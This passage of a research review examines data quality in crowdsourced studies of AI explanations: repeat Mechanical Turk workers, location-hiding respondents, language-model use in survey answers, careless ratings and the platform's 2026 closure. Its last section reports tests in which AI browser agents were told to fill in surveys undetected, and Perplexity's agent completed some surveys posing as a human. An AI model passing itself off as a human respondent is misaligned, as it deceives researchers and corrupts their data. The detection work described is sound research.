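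Study design and recruitment platform could explain some of the variation between studies, but these meta-analyses offer little evidence about either. Atf and Lewis report no moderator analysis. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). Crowd workers may put less effort into using the AI's advice, or researchers may give them different tasks than they give students and professionals. *AutoAnalysis* reports no comparison between Mechanical Turk and other platforms, or between experiments with separate groups and those in which everyone experiences every condition.

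## Who was answering: audits of the worker pool

The results so far assume that workers were separate people who were new to the task, lived where they said they did and paid at least some attention. From the early 2010s on, researchers checked these assumptions by auditing the worker pool.

### The same workers again

A single laboratory could reach only a small fraction of the 500,000 workers Amazon advertised. In *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) pooled records from seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, covering 114,460 completed sessions by 33,408 workers between January 2012 and March 2015.

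To estimate the size of the pool, they used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist marks the first catch, puts it back, and checks how many fish in a second catch have marks. If a tenth of them do, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake. Two large HITs from spring 2015 show the arithmetic. One reached 9,950 workers, the other reached 3,014, and 1,839 workers did both:

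estimated pool = 9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839 ≈ 16,300 workers

Those HITs were unusually large, and large HITs reach more people. Stewart and colleagues used a version of the method that allows for workers joining and leaving, and estimated that the average laboratory had a pool of about 7,300 workers in any three months. About 26% of them left each quarter and newcomers replaced them, so half the pool changed in seven months.

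Two large sets of experiments on explanations each used about half as many workers as an average laboratory could reach in one quarter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed 3,800 different workers for four experiments, and Yin and colleagues needed almost as many for three.

In the pooled records, 36% of workers had taken part in studies by more than one of the seven laboratories, and hundreds of other research groups were using the platform. In an earlier audit of 132 academic studies, cited by Stewart and colleagues, the most active 10% of workers had supplied 41% of the submissions. Experienced workers in that audit did better on a well-known set of trick puzzles but not on new puzzles of the same kind, so they had probably learned the answers to the well-known ones.

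A worker who has seen heatmaps in three other experiments may read them differently from someone who has never seen one. Researchers could exclude workers who had taken part in their own earlier studies, as Yin and colleagues did, but had no list of those who had done similar studies for other laboratories.

### Hidden locations and the decline of 2018

In the summer of 2018, several researchers suddenly began to get nonsense answers from Mechanical Turk. Many suspected bots. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) traces the bad answers mainly to people outside the United States who used rented servers to hide their location and get into studies meant for Americans.

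Kennedy and colleagues checked the internet addresses of nearly 25,000 respondents to surveys that team members had run since 2013. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign address or one that hid their location. The share had already exceeded 15% in April 2015, before the problem caused alarm. For every survey, the researchers had requested workers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 95%. Amazon checked bank and tax details, but a worker could get around these checks by buying an account or having a relative open one.

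To see whether these respondents gave worse answers, the researchers ran a new survey on 22 August 2018 with five quality checks. For example, they asked for a year of birth at the start and an age at the end. Of the 576 people who finished, nine had an address of uncertain status. The others divide as follows:

| Internet address | Respondents | Failed at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US address | 471 | 2.8% |
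| Address that hid the location | 71 | 23.9% |
| Foreign address, not hidden | 25 | 32.0% |

The last two groups made up a sixth of the sample but accounted for 25 of the 39 people who failed a check. Most people in those groups passed all five checks, but passing didn't prove that their data was good. One would expect Americans' party allegiance and political ideology to be closely related, and the correlation was 0.86 among respondents with ordinary addresses but only 0.45 among those who hid their location. Respondents who hid their location also spent 135 seconds on four questions about politics, compared with 30 for ordinary respondents, which suggests that many looked up the answers.

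Webb and Tangney (2022) judged that only 14 of their 529 Mechanical Turk respondents, or 2.6%, were human. In *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) object that readers applied this figure to the whole platform, although Webb and Tangney had said their report did not assess all Mechanical Turk data.

Stricter entry requirements helped less than researchers hoped. A study described by Cambridge Judge Business School found substantial inattention even among "Master" workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and 1,000 accepted HITs. Ray and colleagues set almost the same thresholds for the image-guessing game.

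### Language models in the answers

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports that Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models when asked to summarise a text. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a classifier trained to tell machine-written text from human text. TechSpot's article on the platform's closure, *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026), gives only a figure of 46%, apparently the top of this range. A chatbot saves time on summarising, but clicking a number from 1 to 7 takes less effort than asking a chatbot which number to click.

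Xu and Malkin tested a more ordinary survey in July and August 2025. They asked 250 people in the United States how they felt about drones collecting their data, using a mix of multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Everyone had an approval rate above 98%, and the pay was equivalent to $15 an hour. The same five-minute version ran on both platforms:

| | Mechanical Turk (49 people) | Prolific (50 people) |
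|---|---|---|
| Flagged for using a language model | 83.7% | 8% |
| Admitted using one | 38.8% | 0% |
| Had closely related internet addresses | 40.8% | 0% |

The survey page recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged anyone who pasted text at least once per open-ended question, pasted a telltale phrase such as "Ask ChatGPT", or admitted using AI. The copying and pasting rules flagged 39 of the 49 Mechanical Turk workers, including 17 of the 19 who admitted using AI, so the admissions added only two.

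Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used a language model. Their rules would wrongly flag someone who wrote answers in another program and pasted them in, and would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer. The rules also can't distinguish a worker who had a chatbot write everything from one who used it to tidy up their own sentences. But these errors would have to be far more common on one platform than on the other to explain a gap of 76 percentage points.

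The exact figure for Mechanical Turk is less certain. Even if all 49 respondents were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 92%. Twenty of them had closely related addresses, so a few people or a coordinated group may have filled in the survey many times.

In another version of the survey, Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk workers, which may have reduced chatbot use but didn't improve the data. They estimate that at least 27.5% still used a language model, though this can't be compared directly with the 83.7% because they could no longer use their main detection rules. With pasting blocked, keystroke data were missing for 13.7% of respondents, who may have disabled the code that recorded them, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about how operators should combine data.

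### Who chose the ratings?

A flag on a written answer doesn't show who or what chose the numerical ratings in the same survey. Xu and Malkin say they don't know how the flagged respondents answered the multiple-choice questions. Only 67.4% of flagged respondents got a simple comprehension question right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three leading chatbots all got it right when the researchers tried it, so the flagged respondents should have done better if they had given the whole survey to a chatbot. Many probably used one for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly, or ran a simple script.

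Flagged respondents also differed from the others on six of nine multiple-choice questions about their experiences and opinions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private places such as bedrooms. However, 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so the comparison can't separate the effect of chatbots from other differences between the two platforms' workers.

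Careless ratings are an older danger to studies of explanations than chatbot use, and they threaten more of the studies. Most of the Mechanical Turk experiments in earlier sections appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so random clicking could have affected their results, but chatbots like ChatGPT could not.

### What careless answers do to a result

Suppose a share c of workers in each group answers at random, and the rest answer honestly. The random answers have the same average in both groups, so they add nothing to the difference between them:

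observed difference = (1 − c) × true difference

The sample needed to detect the difference grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c)². If 40% of workers answer at random, a true difference of 0.4 scale points shrinks to 0.24, and the study needs about 2.8 times as many workers. The table assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

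| Share answering at random | Observed difference | Workers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 98 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 121 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 153 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 273 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 2,453 |

These figures are optimistic, because random clicking also spreads the ratings out. On a seven-point scale, random answers have a standard deviation of 2. If honest ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and 40% of workers click at random, the variance of all ratings rises from 1 to about 2.4. The study then needs almost seven times as many workers, rather than 2.8 times as many. Random answers also shrink measured gains in performance. If explanations raise honest workers' accuracy by five percentage points, the study will show a gain of only three.

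Careless workers make real effects harder to find but don't usually create false ones, provided that both groups contain the same share of them. A tedious explanation could make the shares unequal by making more people careless in the group that sees it, much as it can make more people drop out.

Workers who agree with everything are more dangerous, because they can create a relationship out of nothing. Suppose trust and helpfulness are unrelated among honest workers, with both ratings averaging 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Now add a share p of workers who choose 7 for every question. They are high on both scales, and everyone else is lower on both, so the two ratings appear to rise and fall together:

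correlation = 9p / (1 + 9p)

The 9 is the squared distance between 7 and the average honest answer, 4. If 10% of workers always choose 7, the correlation is 0.47. If just under 3% do, it is 0.2, about the average correlation between explainability and trust that Atf and Lewis found across 90 studies. That doesn't show their result is false, but studies that report correlations of this size need to check for people who agree with everything, for example by including questions worded in the opposite direction, like the distrust items on the Jian scale.

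The same habit can distort the link between ratings and performance. Half of the AI's answers were wrong in the study by Pafla and colleagues, so a few people who accepted every answer and gave top ratings could have contributed to the negative correlation between trust and scores.

### Attention, pay and stakes

Researchers usually try to catch careless workers with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result depends on the check. Participants from Prolific predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation with the suggestion.

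In the questionnaire, 8.7% of participants failed an ordinary attention check. As a second check, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of those who passed the first check, 87% failed the second. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Spillner and colleagues now think they hid the check too well, though their first reaction was that almost nobody was taking part seriously. The check was also in the easiest case, where everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Participants generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own choice. Their accuracy also counts against the researchers' first reaction. Participants improved from 65.5% correct on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones, and final choices made in under two seconds were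 right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds.

People answer easy cases quickly, which could hide a benefit of careful reading, so these figures don't show that people can absorb an explanation in two seconds. The AI was also right in 11 of the 15 cases, so anyone who copied it every time would have scored 73.3%, slightly above the participants' average. People can work sensibly on a task and still ignore the explanation, so researchers can't tell from accuracy and a passed attention check alone whether anyone read it.

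Excluding workers who fail an attention check given after the explanation can bias a comparison, just as unequal dropout can. Researchers can avoid this by checking attention before they assign workers to groups.

There is little evidence that higher pay makes workers answer more carefully. Stewart and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it brought workers in faster without changing the quality of their answers. The seven laboratories they studied paid a median of $5.54 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Xu and Malkin paid almost three times that median and still flagged most of their Mechanical Turk sample. Fair pay is right whatever it does to the data. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes relying on the platform as a full-time job after an illness, and rejects the idea that workers freely chose low pay.

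Researchers can also raise the stakes of each answer, as Haduong and Smith (2024) did in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, with 302 people from Prolific and the same collection of hotel reviews as Lai and Tan. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules: a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, the same bonus with an 80-cent loss for a wrong one, and the bonus only for correct answers within 30 seconds.

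The threat of losing money made participants spend 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer on the AI's advice, but hardly changed how well they did. With the time limit, they finished in about 20 seconds instead of 30 and were less accurate. Extra effort was unlikely to help because people can barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, and the AI was right on only half of the reviews. Higher stakes might help more on a task that people can do well if they try, but not with helpfulness ratings, which have no correct answer to reward.

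### The closure

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. In late August it announced that the service would close on 30 September, and it did. Amazon's only explanation was that the decision followed "an assessment". TechSpot pointed to years of decline and to competition from Prolific and from companies that recruit people to train AI models, but Amazon has not confirmed that these were the causes.

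Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last submissions, and transaction histories remain available until 28 January 2027, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). CloudResearch retired its Mechanical Turk tools for researchers on the day of the closure, according to the page for *Connect*, the panel it offers as a replacement.

Researchers can no longer repeat a Mechanical Turk study on the original platform. If a new experiment on another platform fails to find an old effect, the original result may have been a fluke, or the two groups of people may differ. Researchers also can't use Mechanical Turk to invite former workers back, for example to see whether they would give the same trust ratings.

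The loss is less serious because the pool was never stable. If 26% of workers left every quarter, as Stewart and colleagues estimated, only about 9% of the original pool would have remained two years later, so a repeat on the same platform would have reached mostly different people anyway. Researchers can reuse an old experiment's materials, random assignment and comparison groups on a new platform. They can also run the repeat on two panels at once to see how much the result depends on who is answering.

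### What other platforms fix

Moving to Prolific solves part of the problem. Xu and Malkin flagged far fewer people there and found no clusters of related addresses. They also cite Peer and colleagues, who found more serious quality problems on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific or CloudResearch. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none, down from 8%, but that drop could easily be chance.

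Other evidence is less reassuring. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions. In their own survey of 155 researchers, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed machine-written answers. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey. Recruiting from a better panel also doesn't ensure that people read the explanations. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the participants who spent less than five seconds on so many of the explanations all came from Prolific.

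Automated respondents are a newer threat. Velutharambath and colleagues cite Westwood (2025) as finding that language models' answers can pass standard quality checks. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three browser agents, AI systems that can open a web page and fill in a form on their own. They gave the agents their drone survey 270 times with short instructions, such as to complete it without being detected. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity's agent completed 63 surveys between them and reported in 61 of those that an AI had helped. When asked for human answers, Claude refused all 30 times, but Perplexity's agent still completed seven of 30 surveys.

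That honesty may not last, since a worker could tell an agent to lie. Other signs of automation are easier to find in written answers than in ratings. Perplexity's agent pasted its text and Claude's produced text without any recorded keystrokes, and researchers could look for either sign. Neither would reveal an agent that clicked a helpfulness rating, because people don't normally type or paste anything to do that either.
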